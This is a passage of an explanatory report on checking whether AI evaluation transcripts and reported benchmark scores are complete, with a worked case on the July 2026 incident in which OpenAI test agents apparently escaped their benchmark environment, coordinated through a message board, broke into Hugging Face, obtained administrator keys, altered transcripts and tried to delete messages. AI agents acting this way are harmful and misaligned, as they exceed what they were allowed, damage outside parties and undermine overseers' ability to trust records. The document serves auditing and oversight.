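Suppose the auditor matches 90% of the sampled runs, and *s* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.01. Then *c* is 0.89/0.94, or about 0.95. About 5% of the runs are missing, although the auditor failed to match 10% of the sample.

The auditor can measure *s* using runs that have the same identifier in both records, since their transcripts are known to be present. The auditor hides the identifiers of 200 such runs and tries to match the runs to their transcripts using the remaining fields. If the auditor finds 190 of the 200 transcripts, *s* is 0.95. To measure *f*, the auditor removes the transcripts of 200 matched runs from a copy of the set, then searches the copy for them. If the auditor links two of these runs to other runs' transcripts, *f* is 0.01.

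These rates are also uncertain. With 190 successes in 200 attempts, the 95% interval for *s* runs from about 0.91 to 0.98. Those two values give coverage of 99% and 92%, before allowing for sampling error in *r*. If *s* were 0.90, an observed match rate of 0.90 would be consistent with no missing transcripts. An error in *f* matters much less when coverage is high, because there are few absent runs that could produce a false match.

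The test runs should be about as hard to match as the rest. Runs that have lost their identifiers may also lack other fields. If so, the measured *s* will be too high and the auditor will overstate the missing share. A more careful search can find many more matches. In an early set of transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, Wijk and colleagues traced three of 15 messages to their authors, and OpenAI later found six with a more detailed search.

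If the formula gives a coverage above 100%, sampling error may be the cause, or the auditor may have underestimated *s*. The correction applies only to the total, so it doesn't show which of the unmatched runs are missing or which apparent matches are false.

### Estimating the total from two incomplete lists

So far, we have treated the independent record as a full list of runs. If it has gaps too, the auditor can use capture-recapture, a method that ecologists developed to count animals. They catch, mark and release some animals, then catch a second group later. If 20% of the second group have marks, the first group was probably about 20% of the population.

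An auditor can treat the supplied set as the first catch and an outside log as the second. Suppose the developer supplies 1,200 runs, the log contains 900, and 810 runs are in both. The supplied set contains 90% of the runs in the log, so it probably contains about 90% of all runs. The estimated total is:

1,200 × 900 / 810 ≈ 1,333

The supplied set is therefore missing about 133 runs. The auditor can name 90 of them, because they are in the log. The other 43 are an inference, since they appear in neither list. Random error alone gives a 95% interval of about 1,317 to 1,350 for the total, but this interval is valid only under several assumptions:

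- Both lists cover the same population, with the same dates, accounts and models.
- Every entry is a real run in scope, and neither list contains duplicates.
- The auditor matches the lists correctly. If 40 of the 810 matches were overlooked, the estimate would rise to 1,403.
- A run's presence in one list doesn't make it more or less likely to be in the other.

The last assumption is the hardest to meet. Runs that crash early, for example, may leave no transcript and little trace in an outside log. The two lists then tend to contain the same runs, so their overlap is large and the supplied set looks more complete than it is. The table shows how a true total of 1,500 could produce the same three counts:

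| Runs | True total | Supplied set | Outside log | In both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | 1,000 | 1,000 | 750 | 750 | 1,000 |
| Crashed | 500 | 200 | 150 | 60 | 500 |
| All | 1,500 | 1,200 | 900 | 810 | 1,333 |

The combined estimate puts 43 runs in neither list, but 210 crashed runs are in neither, so the estimate is 167 too low. The auditor can correct the error by estimating finished and crashed runs separately and adding the results, but only if both lists record whether each run crashed. Within each group, a run must also be equally likely to appear in the log whether or not the developer supplied its transcript.

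The opposite error occurs when a run in one list is less likely to be in the other. For example, the developer may have exported most of its transcripts from an account that the outside log barely covers. The overlap is then too small, and the estimated total is too high.

Capture-recapture can still work when a developer has removed transcripts selectively. If the outside log misses runs at random, it will contain the same share of withheld runs as of supplied ones, and the estimate will be sound on average. But if the developer ran the withheld runs through a route that the log did not cover, they will appear in neither list and the estimate will not count them.

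With only two lists, the auditor cannot tell from the counts alone whether the lists are independent. A third list lets the auditor model some of the dependence between pairs of lists, but all three may still miss the same runs. It is therefore safest to report a capture-recapture estimate as rough and to list the confirmed missing runs separately.

### Choosing the unit to sample

The independent record may list messages or calls to a model rather than runs. If the auditor draws messages at random, an agent that sent 1,000 messages is 100 times as likely to be picked on each draw as one that sent ten, and an agent that sent none cannot be picked.

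The effect can be large. Suppose a test had 100 agents:

| Agents | Number | Messages from each | Transcripts supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Quiet | 80 | 10 | 30 |
| Silent | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The 100 agents sent 10,800 messages, of which 10,300 came from the 40 agents whose transcripts the developer supplied. A sample of messages would suggest coverage of about 95%. That is correct as a share of messages, but the developer supplied transcripts from only 40% of the agents.

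The auditor should therefore count in the same unit as the developer's claim. If the developer claims to have supplied a transcript for every agent, the auditor needs a list of agents, such as a cloud provider's record of the sandboxes it started. If no such list exists, the auditor can weight each sampled message by one divided by the number of messages its sender sent. Each agent that sent at least one message then counts equally on average, and the estimate in this example would be about 44%, or 40 of 90. Wijk and colleagues used similar weights when they estimated how often agents sent files, so that a file split into many fragments counted only once.

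A weighted estimate would be imprecise because only about 22 of the 300 sampled messages would come from quiet agents. The auditor also needs to know who wrote each message, including messages whose authors are missing from the supplied set. Weighting cannot bring the ten silent agents into the estimate.

The same bias affects a sample of calls from a model provider's log, because long runs make more calls than short ones. Most runs that crash or end in a refusal after a few steps could be missing from the supplied set, and the estimated coverage of calls would change little.

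Sampling messages has the advantage of being able to detect transcripts that are present but cut short. The auditor searches the transcripts for each sampled message, so a message from the lost part of a transcript counts as missing. Partly for this reason, Wijk and colleagues estimated that their dataset included the agents behind well over 95% of the message-board activity but only a bit over 90% of the activity itself.

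### Runs outside the sampling frame

A sample provides evidence only about the list the auditor drew it from. Suppose the provider's log contains 10,000 runs and all of them have transcripts, but the developer also made 500 runs on its own copy of the model and supplied none of those transcripts. The auditor would find no gaps in a sample of 300 log entries, or even in all 10,000, although the supplied transcripts cover only 95.2% of the 10,500 runs.

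PCAOB treats the same problem in financial audits as part of nonsampling risk, which, unlike sampling risk, may not fall as the sample grows.

A confidence interval doesn't allow for this problem. The auditor should therefore say what the percentage refers to, such as "runs in the provider's log for these two accounts from 1 to 20 March". To estimate coverage of the whole population, the auditor needs two more quantities:

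population coverage = *gc* + (1 − *g*)*h*

Here *g* is the share of all runs that appear in the log, *c* is the share of logged runs that the supplied set includes, and *h* is the share of unlogged runs that it includes. The sample measures only *c*, not *g* or *h*.

If the auditor launches 50 test runs and all of them appear in the log, the rule of three gives a lower limit of 94% for *g*. If all 300 sampled runs have transcripts, the lower limit for *c* is 99%. The auditor knows nothing about *h*, which could be zero, so coverage of the population could be as low as 93%. Because each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, the auditor can be only about 90% confident that both hold.

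Even this calculation assumes that the developer launched all its runs in the same way as the auditor's test runs.

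## A worked case: transcripts of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The outside investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face tested whether the transcripts supplied to them were complete. They drew messages at random from one record and searched the transcripts for the messages' authors. They found that the first transcripts covered only a minority of the attack, and OpenAI then supplied about a thousand more.

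The agents in the attack were being tested on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through a specified vulnerability. About 700 of the 1,200 agents that used the message board in OpenAI's package repository joined the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, investigated the agents' behaviour. They published their report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

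### Terms of access

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the benchmark contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

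The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had no direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure, so OpenAI staff supplied every file, but the investigators could ask for more data. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers, partly to learn how OpenAI had assembled the datasets. They could run GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents, but not the internal research model behind the other 95%, because OpenAI had withdrawn it from research use.

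### How the supplied set grew

| Visit | Transcripts | Entries from the message board |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000, then 1.2 million late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million |

In their first draft, Wijk and colleagues wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete the data were. On 3 August they sent OpenAI a proposal for broader datasets, but offered to continue with the existing ones as long as their report described the gaps. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing datasets because reconstructing all the requested data would take substantial extra time.

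On the second visit, the investigators learned that OpenAI had selected the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. Such a search can miss agents that helped in other ways or used different words. The investigators tested the set and concluded in their second draft, on 7 August, that it contained a minority of the agent activity related to the attack. OpenAI repeated the test, got a similar result and invited them back to examine a larger set.

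For the third visit, the investigators specified what they would need to verify completeness, and OpenAI agreed to provide most of it. The new set came from a text search for the name of the message board in ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July. The search returned 1,074 transcripts from the internal model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, some of which were already in the earlier set. An outsider can understand this selection rule and see what it leaves out, which is much harder with a list of intrusion signs.

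### Tracing messages to their authors

The board's 1.2 million entries served as the sampling frame. Most were fragments of about 6,000 files, but roughly 63,000 were separate messages. The investigators drew 100 of the messages at random and had an AI agent search the set of transcripts for each one's author. If the search is reliable, a message whose author isn't found means the set is missing a transcript of an agent that used the board.

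Of the 100 messages in the first test, 15 concerned the attack. The investigators traced three of these to their authors, and OpenAI later traced six. OpenAI then drew 2,000 messages, kept about 300 that were very clearly about attacking Hugging Face, and traced 25% of them. It estimated that the set contained the authors' transcripts for roughly 30%, and that its search had missed some. If so, the search found about five out of six of the authors it could have found.

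OpenAI's replication is credible evidence of a gap, because the company had no obvious reason to make its own data look less complete. The larger sample also made the result much more precise. With only 15 messages, the investigators could not have told whether the set contained 10% or 40% of the activity.

The final test used a new random sample of 100 messages from 7 to 13 July. The investigators told the AI agent to search exhaustively and to try again by other methods if it failed. They sorted the results as follows:

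| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the author and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found a likely author, but its transcript ended before the message | 3 |
| Found the author, but a container reset had erased that part of the transcript | 2 |
| Found a likely author, but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found the likely author of a script that sent the message | 1 |
| Found no author | 1 |

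A container is the isolated environment in which an agent works. A reset returns it to an earlier state and removes recent activity from the transcript. The rows add up to 101, although the sample contained 100 messages. In their text, the investigators say they found the action for 93 messages, only the agent for six and neither for one, which adds up to 100. One message may appear in two rows, or one row may be too high by one. The error could change either result by only about one percentage point.

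### Comparing the results with the claims

From the final test, Wijk and colleagues drew the two estimates mentioned earlier: "well over 95%" of the board's activity came from agents in the set, and the transcripts captured "a bit over 90%" of it. They gave no confidence intervals, but the counts are enough to calculate exact ones by the Clopper-Pearson method:

| Test | Traced | Share | 95% interval |
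|---|---|---|---|
| Early set, investigators' search | 3 of 15 | 20% | 4% to 48% |
| Early set, OpenAI's more detailed search | 6 of 15 | 40% | 16% to 68% |
| Early set, OpenAI's larger sample | About 75 of 300 | 25% | 20% to 30% |
| Final set, author found | 99 of 100 | 99% | 94.6% to almost 100% |
| Final set, writing action found | 93 of 100 | 93% | 86% to 97% |

The first claim fits the best estimate of 99%, but the interval extends slightly below 95%. If 5% of the messages had authors outside the set, a sample of 100 would contain no more than one such message about 3.7% of the time. The sample is therefore fairly good evidence for "over 95%" and weaker evidence for "well over". The investigators also inferred some likely authors from clues such as an agent's name. Counting only the 95 messages with a definite author gives an interval of 89% to 98%.

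The second claim fits the best estimate of 93%, although the true figure could be as low as 86%. The investigators also used another method to estimate that resets had erased 3–4% of these agents' activity after they encountered the board. The calculation first gave 7.5%, which they considered too high, but OpenAI redacted the reasons, so readers cannot check the adjustment. In the sample, two messages out of 100 fell into gaps left by resets, which fits the lower estimate better, but a share of messages isn't the same as a share of running time.

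All these percentages are shares of messages, so agents that posted little barely affect them. An agent that posted once had about a 1 in 630 chance of being in the sample.

The samples also excluded files, which made up about 87% of the board's entries when counted by fragment. Agents used files to share tools and long research notes. The tests would have missed an agent that uploaded files but posted no separate messages.

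### The message board as a comparison record

The board was not independent of OpenAI, which ran the repository, copied the board on 20 July and supplied the copy. To hide an agent from the test, someone would have had to remove both its transcript and its messages. Other agents' transcripts might still have quoted those messages, which would make the removal harder to conceal. There is no public evidence that OpenAI removed anything, and it repeatedly supplied more data when asked, but the test could not rule out removal.

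The test was better at detecting missing transcripts when the matching messages were still on the board. Suppose OpenAI's search had missed the transcripts of agents that wrote 10% of the messages. A sample of 100 messages would then contain ten untraceable ones on average, and the chance of finding at most one would be about 1 in 3,000. The final result is therefore strong evidence against a large accidental gap among the agents that wrote most of the messages.

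However, the agents had written the messages and may have been able to delete them. The investigators' scans found some attempts to edit or delete messages but none that succeeded, and the investigators considered it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board. They noted that agents had administrator permissions by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, and that any changes on the 19th could have affected their data.

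The risk may have started earlier, because OpenAI's technical report describes agents obtaining the repository's administrator signing key on 13 July. Agents may therefore have been able to change the board for a week before OpenAI copied it. The investigators had no transcripts of the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, so they couldn't check whether agents had deleted messages during it. Random deletions would barely change the tracing result, but the result would be too high if agents had mainly deleted messages by authors whose transcripts were also missing.

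To help detect deletions, an auditor could compare in the other direction, looking for messages from the transcripts in the copy of the board. The best messages to trace would be those that another agent had read, because they must have reached the board. If a message was missing from the copy, the auditor would have to check whether an agent had deleted it or posted it somewhere else.

The investigators had much of the material needed to test for deleted messages. To classify the agents' work, they built a second dataset of about 110,000 apparently distinct messages from the transcripts. The board held a little over 70,000 messages and files. They thought most of the surplus came from messages that agents had tried and failed to post, and some from duplicates. That is plausible, but they did not report matching the surplus against the board.

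### Agents and messages outside the test

The final transcripts came from a search for the same message board the test messages came from. An agent that wrote to the board would normally have the board's name in its transcript, so the search should have found that transcript. The test checked whether the search had worked and whether OpenAI had supplied the results. It could not detect an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board.

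Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never used the board. The new search returned 1,196 transcripts, but the final collection had about 1,300, so about 100 must have come only from the earlier set. OpenAI had chosen the earlier set for signs of the intrusion, which suggests that some relevant agents did not match the later search. But some of the 100 may fall outside the later search's dates or be missing the part that named the board. An auditor could read these transcripts to learn why the search did not return them.

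The search also covered only two models, although OpenAI had launched agents based on several. The test could partly reveal this gap, because a message from a third model would have had no author in the set. With one untraced message in 100, the interval is consistent with other models having written up to about 5% of the messages.

The agents also communicated through other parts of the repository, and some exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI estimated that the part supplied to the investigators held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication that went through the repository in the period. The investigators considered this estimate consistent with their understanding but did not examine it carefully.

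OpenAI also reports that on 20 July its staff disabled 311 package-system repositories that agents had used for message-board communication. This is consistent with the 95% estimate, because one repository could have held nearly all the messages, and agents may have started using many of the others after 13 July. But the estimate depends on how many messages each repository held in the period, which OpenAI did not publish.

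If the supplied board held exactly 95% of the communication through the repository, and the transcripts captured 93% of that, the transcripts would contain at least 88% of the total. Using the lower limit of 86% instead of 93% reduces this to about 82%. Both figures assume that the transcripts contain none of the communication elsewhere in the repository. This is too pessimistic, because the investigators learned about some of that communication from the transcripts.

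The agents had altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts, so tracing a message to its author does not guarantee that the rest of that agent's transcript is accurate.

### The reliability of the AI search

The transcripts were too long for three people to search by hand, with many running to millions of tokens, so the investigators used AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol for the tracing and most of their other analysis. They found that the agents were often unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a draft figure, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no specific case of it lying about the evidence, but were not confident they would have detected one.

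The main threat to the final result is a false match, in which the search assigns a message to the wrong agent. The investigators did not publish a false-match rate, although they could have measured one by removing known authors' transcripts and repeating the search, as in the previous section.

The early results roughly limit how often OpenAI's search could have produced false matches. It traced only 25% of about 300 messages when most of their authors were missing from the set it searched. If false matches had been common, it would have traced more. Allowing for sampling error, its false-match rate was probably no more than about 30%.

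If the final search had the same false-match rate and missed no authors, the correction formula from the previous section would reduce the share of messages with an author in the set from 99% to 98.6%, and the share with a writing action in the set from 93% to 90%. False matches would have to be much more common than this to overturn the first result. However, the final search could have produced more of them, because the investigators told the AI agent to keep trying when it found nothing.

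### Hugging Face's records

Hugging Face's own logs would be a better comparison record, because OpenAI did not write or hold them. Hugging Face first detected the attack through its anomaly monitoring and brought in outside forensic specialists, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the attack to OpenAI's own agents.

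On 27 July, Hugging Face published a technical timeline of the attack. According to an extract in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), it covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July, grouped into about 6,280 clusters. Hugging Face reconstructed the actions from the attacker's logs on an outside code sandbox, where the agents had run commands, and correlated actions with its own platform logs. The sandbox logs are weaker evidence than the platform logs because the agents controlled the sandbox for part of the period.

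The timeline also counts different events from the investigators' report. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the actions down by day:

| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Escape from the test environment and setting up remote control |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spread through servers and networks |
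| 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Removal of data, attempts to keep access, and clean-up |

About 28% of these actions took place on 9 and 10 July. The investigators say the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Anyone comparing the records would first have to decide whether to count the earlier preparation as part of the attack.

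The two companies did compare some evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Its investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's package repository and the same outside storage account. These matches showed that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident, but not whether either company's records were complete.

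Wijk and colleagues made limited use of Hugging Face's account, which helped them describe the technical steps of the attack. Their transcripts also matched its date for when agents lost access, 13 July. They do not report taking actions from Hugging Face's timeline or logs and searching for them in the transcripts. OpenAI's account of its initial response does not describe such a test either, and no one appears to have published one.

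That test would help fill the largest gap in the tracing exercise, because Hugging Face's logs should include actions by agents that never used the board. An auditor could draw 300 actions at random from them and look for a transcript containing each one. The result would apply only to actions that Hugging Face had recovered, but OpenAI would have had no part in choosing them.

The matching would be harder than it was for the board. Many agents sent requests through the same sandbox, so a network address often wouldn't identify which agent had sent a request. The times of individual actions in the transcripts had also been reconstructed. In the investigators' main check, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 90% of the errors were within about a minute. That check worked best where a transcript contained many known times, and some estimates elsewhere could be wrong by hours.

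On 11 July, Hugging Face recorded an average of about five actions a minute, so a window of one minute on either side of an action would contain about 11 candidates. The text of a command or the name of an uploaded dataset would often identify the right one. For the rest, the auditor could use scored matching and report the uncertain cases separately.

Comparing the published accounts would also reveal smaller differences. The investigators say an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI says an agent found 14 that day. Both may be describing the same event, for example if the investigators counted only some of the credentials. The investigators could not ask about such differences before publication because OpenAI had not shown them its report.

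### The dispute over access

Critics objected that OpenAI had too much control for the investigation to count as independent. OpenAI chose the dates, supplied all the data and the free computing credits, and could redact non-public information from the published report. The investigators could not run the main model involved, and they may need OpenAI's goodwill to take part in a future investigation. Some critics argued that the investigators should have withdrawn when they could not examine how the agents began to coordinate.

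Wijk and colleagues acknowledged part of this criticism in their report. They wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected their judgement while they drafted the report and negotiated redactions. But they stood by their conclusions about the questions in scope. They took no payment, and they stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the redactions they had marked. They credited OpenAI with answering questions openly and sharing more data when asked.

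METR received less access than it says a thorough investigation requires. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists METR's requirements, which include running every model involved, reproducing the behaviour, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar incidents. The investigators obtained interviews and a large set of transcripts, but they could not run the main model, and their scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training.

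The restrictions on dates matter more for completeness than the right to redact. A redaction can keep a finding from readers, but the investigators would still have seen the evidence. The agreed dates excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which happened between 13 and 19 July. Platformer criticised this omission and considered OpenAI's own discussion of the episode minimal.

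*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* made the related complaint that OpenAI's report contains almost no verbatim reasoning from the models. This leaves readers little original material to compare with OpenAI's description of events the investigators did not examine.

The data also had a gap within the agreed period. The investigators' tests covered messages from 7 to 13 July, only seven of the 18 days in scope. For the earlier days they saw one transcript, which OpenAI supplied at their request. It came from the agent believed to have been the first to gain administrator access to the repository, and it showed that agents were already using a message board on 26 June. OpenAI attested that the missing period contained no critical steps related to the incident.

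OpenAI told the investigators that the earlier messages had disappeared when it switched to a new copy of the repository on 6 July. But OpenAI wrote in its technical report that it had taken the old copy offline on 5 July and "preserved its storage". Both statements can be true, since the new copy could have started empty while the old files remained on a disk. If those files include the earlier messages, an investigator could sample the messages and search for their authors' transcripts, provided OpenAI kept the transcripts too.

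## Checking reported scores for missing evaluations and test cases

The Hugging Face investigators had transcripts to trace, but many auditors receive only a table of scores. Every score in the table can be correct and the table can still mislead, because the developer chose which results to include. What the auditor should compare depends on what the developer may have left out:

| Omission | Example | Comparison |
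|---|---|---|
| Test cases | A score on 477 of a benchmark's 500 tasks | Identifiers of the scored tasks with the benchmark's published list |
| Attempts | The best of several runs of the whole benchmark | Results with the planned number of attempts and the usage log |
| Model variants | The best of 27 candidate models | Reported models with the benchmark host's submission records |
| Whole evaluations | A biology test that the report never mentions | The report with a register, or with the developer's earlier reports and testing policy |

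### How much selection can add

Suppose a developer has *n* equally good variants of a model, tests each one once and reports only the highest score. If the random errors in the scores are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected reported score is:

true score + σ × *E*(*n*)

Here *E*(*n*) is the average maximum of *n* draws from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. For example, if every variant has a 60% chance of passing each of 500 tasks, independently of the others, σ is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 500, or about 2.2 percentage points.

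| Equal variants tested | *E*(*n*) | Expected reported score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 61.2% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 63.4% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 64.4% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 64.9% |

The gain depends heavily on the noise. Many models always solve some tasks and never solve others, so their scores vary less. If only 100 of the 500 tasks are uncertain, each with a 50% chance of success, σ is one point and the best of ten gains only 1.5 points. If the variants differ in quality, the reported score can rise further, but part of that gain is real if the developer releases the variant it picked.

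The same arithmetic applies when a developer runs one model ten times and reports the best run. Suppose the developer reported 63.4%, and an auditor repeats the benchmark ten times and gets an average of 60%. A developer that ran the benchmark only once would score at least that high about one time in 15, so an auditor can't tell luck from selection using a single score. If the scores on ten separate benchmarks all fell by a similar amount when repeated, luck would be an unlikely explanation, although a different prompt or harness might still account for the drop.

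The auditor can look for missing attempts directly by asking for every result and counting them by task. A plan of five attempts at each of 500 tasks should produce 2,500 results, and any task with fewer than five needs an explanation. Counting won't reveal that a developer carried out the whole plan six times and supplied the best set, since that set has no gaps, but a model provider's usage log would show about six times the expected use.

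### Test cases missing from a public benchmark

SWE-bench Verified is a public benchmark of 500 programming tasks. In each task, a model has to fix a reported problem in real software, and automated tests check the fix. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations on the benchmark, reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that OpenAI used 477 of the tasks to evaluate GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 to evaluate Claude Sonnet 3.7.

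Epoch AI says such exclusions are fairly common. It leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its infrastructure, some because their tests need network access and others because they require conflicting software versions. Anthropic later fixed the problems in its own setup and used all 500 tasks.

An auditor can calculate how much the 23 tasks omitted for GPT-5 could change its score. Counting them as failures multiplies the score by 477/500, or 0.954. For example, a model that scored 75% on the 477 tasks would score 71.6% on all 500 if it failed every omitted task and 76.2% if it passed them all. The largest possible drop is 4.6 percentage points, for a model that scored 100% on the 477.

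The true effect may be much smaller. Epoch AI found that at least one earlier run had solved 11 of its 16 excluded tasks. Leaving out the 16 would change GPT-5 Mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%. This is good evidence that Epoch AI's exclusions barely affect scores, but it doesn't cover the 23 tasks missing from the GPT-5 evaluation, which may be different tasks.

To check for missing test cases, the auditor needs the identifier and result of every scored task, and the published task list for the same release of the benchmark. Any identifier that appears only in the published list is an omission, while one that appears only in the developer's results may come from another release. As with transcripts, the auditor should count distinct identifiers, not rows.

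The developer should give a reason for each omitted task and say whether it decided to omit the task before or after seeing the result. The auditor can then look up how other models did on the omitted tasks, or run those tasks on a system where they work. When two developers omitted different tasks, the fairest comparison uses only the tasks both included. If one developer included 477 of 500 tasks and the other included 489, they have at least 466 in common.

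A benchmark can be poor even when its list of test cases is complete. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model the company tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. The models had therefore seen at least some of the benchmark in training.

### Model variants tested on Chatbot Arena

An auditor can't detect hidden variants from a list of test cases, because each variant may have been tested on the full list. The auditor needs records from whoever hosted the tests. The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to calculate a score for each model. It lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels, but publishes scores only for publicly available models.

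In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. To find private variants, they collected about 5,800 random contests from the site between January and March 2025. They counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included the separate leaderboard for models that process images.

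These counts are minimums. A variant that took part in one in every 2,000 contests throughout the period would have had about a 5% chance of being missing from the sample, and a variant that was on the site for only a few days could easily have been missed.

To measure the benefit of submitting several variants, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model from the AI developer Cohere, which employs several of the paper's authors. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. If the published margins of roughly 21 points are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. With this much noise, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would score about 22 points above its true level on average.

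The paper also reports simulations with larger gains, but its figures are inconsistent. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points for testing 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points for testing 20. Under the formula above, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first gain and about 27 points to produce the second.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, the site's operator, disputed much of the paper. It objected that the simulated gain depends on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies a standard error of about 5, and said the gain would disappear as new votes came in. It also pointed out that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, and that any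 provider could submit as many variants as the system had room for.

The criticism of the 100-point figure is fair. But selection is still a problem when the intervals overlap, because a developer that always reports the higher of two scores will report too high a score on average. LMArena didn't dispute the count of 27, and the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* kept it. Whatever the size of the gain, a reader of the public leaderboard could not tell how many variants a developer had tried.

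Even the number of Cohere's own tests depends on which dates and models are included. The researchers counted four private variants from January to March, while LMArena counted nine pre-release models, including some that process images, from January until its reply.

New votes remove the effect of lucky early ones only if visitors tested the same model that was released. Meta's entry for Llama 4 was a version customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the site's operator said Meta should have made this clearer and that the operator would add the released version to the site. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying in an interview that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. An auditor should therefore ask which checkpoint produced each score in a table.

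LMArena, now called Arena, has since changed some of its rules. Under its *Leaderboard Policy* of 8 September 2025, the site marks an anonymously tested model's score as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its release. The label appeared on the leaderboard on 18 September, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

By 30 April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* also said that nobody could stop the test of a public model once it had begun, and that Arena would publish the score. A developer that offers a model on the site before release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. These rules prevent developers from withdrawing a public model because it scored poorly, and make it easier to challenge a developer that releases a different model from the one tested.

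Tests of private variants still leave no public record. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, lets a developer test several unreleased variants and withdraw any of them, and Arena shares the results only with the developer. Singh and colleagues had recommended that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and set a public limit on variants, such as three at a time.

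Arena's own files should therefore be a good record to check the developer's data against. An auditor could ask the developer to authorise Arena to release the label, test dates, number of votes and score of every variant the developer submitted, including those it withdrew early.

### Whole evaluations and the value of a register

An auditor can't tell from a developer's report alone whether the developer ran an evaluation it never mentions, but can look for tests that the developer would be expected to have run. The auditor has reason to ask about a benchmark that appears in the reports on three consecutive models but not the next one, or about a missing test that the company promised in its safety policy. The omission may be justified, as when OpenAI decided to stop using SWE-bench Verified.

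It is unclear how often developers leave out evaluations because of poor results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared nine benchmarks for which leading laboratories had published scores with ten for which they had not. It found no statistically significant evidence that developers were optimising for the benchmarks or reporting scores strategically. But 19 benchmarks are a small sample, and a benchmark counted as reported if a laboratory had published even one score on it. The comparison could therefore miss a developer that published a benchmark score for one model but not for the next.

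A register removes much of this uncertainty because it fixes the list of tests before anyone knows the results. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, keeps one for clinical trials. Companies must register every trial they intend to use to support an application and the exact methods for collecting and analysing the data. They must later report the results obtained by those methods.

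Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the published articles. They matched trials to articles by drug, dose, number of patients, length, comparison drug and principal investigator. If they found no article for a trial, they asked the manufacturer, with a certified letter as the last step, before concluding that the trial was unpublished.

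| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

A doctor reading the journals would have seen positive results in 48 of 51 trials, or 94%. According to the FDA, only 38 of the 74 trials, or 51%, were positive. The average effect of the drugs also looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data.

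Missing trials explain only part of the difference. The FDA judged 37 of the 51 published trials positive, or 73%. The share rose to 94% in the published articles because 11 of them highlighted a favourable result other than the one the trial was designed to test. Nine of those 11 omitted the planned main result. An auditor who only checked that every trial had an article would have missed this. A register of AI evaluations should therefore set the scoring rule in advance, as well as the list of tests.

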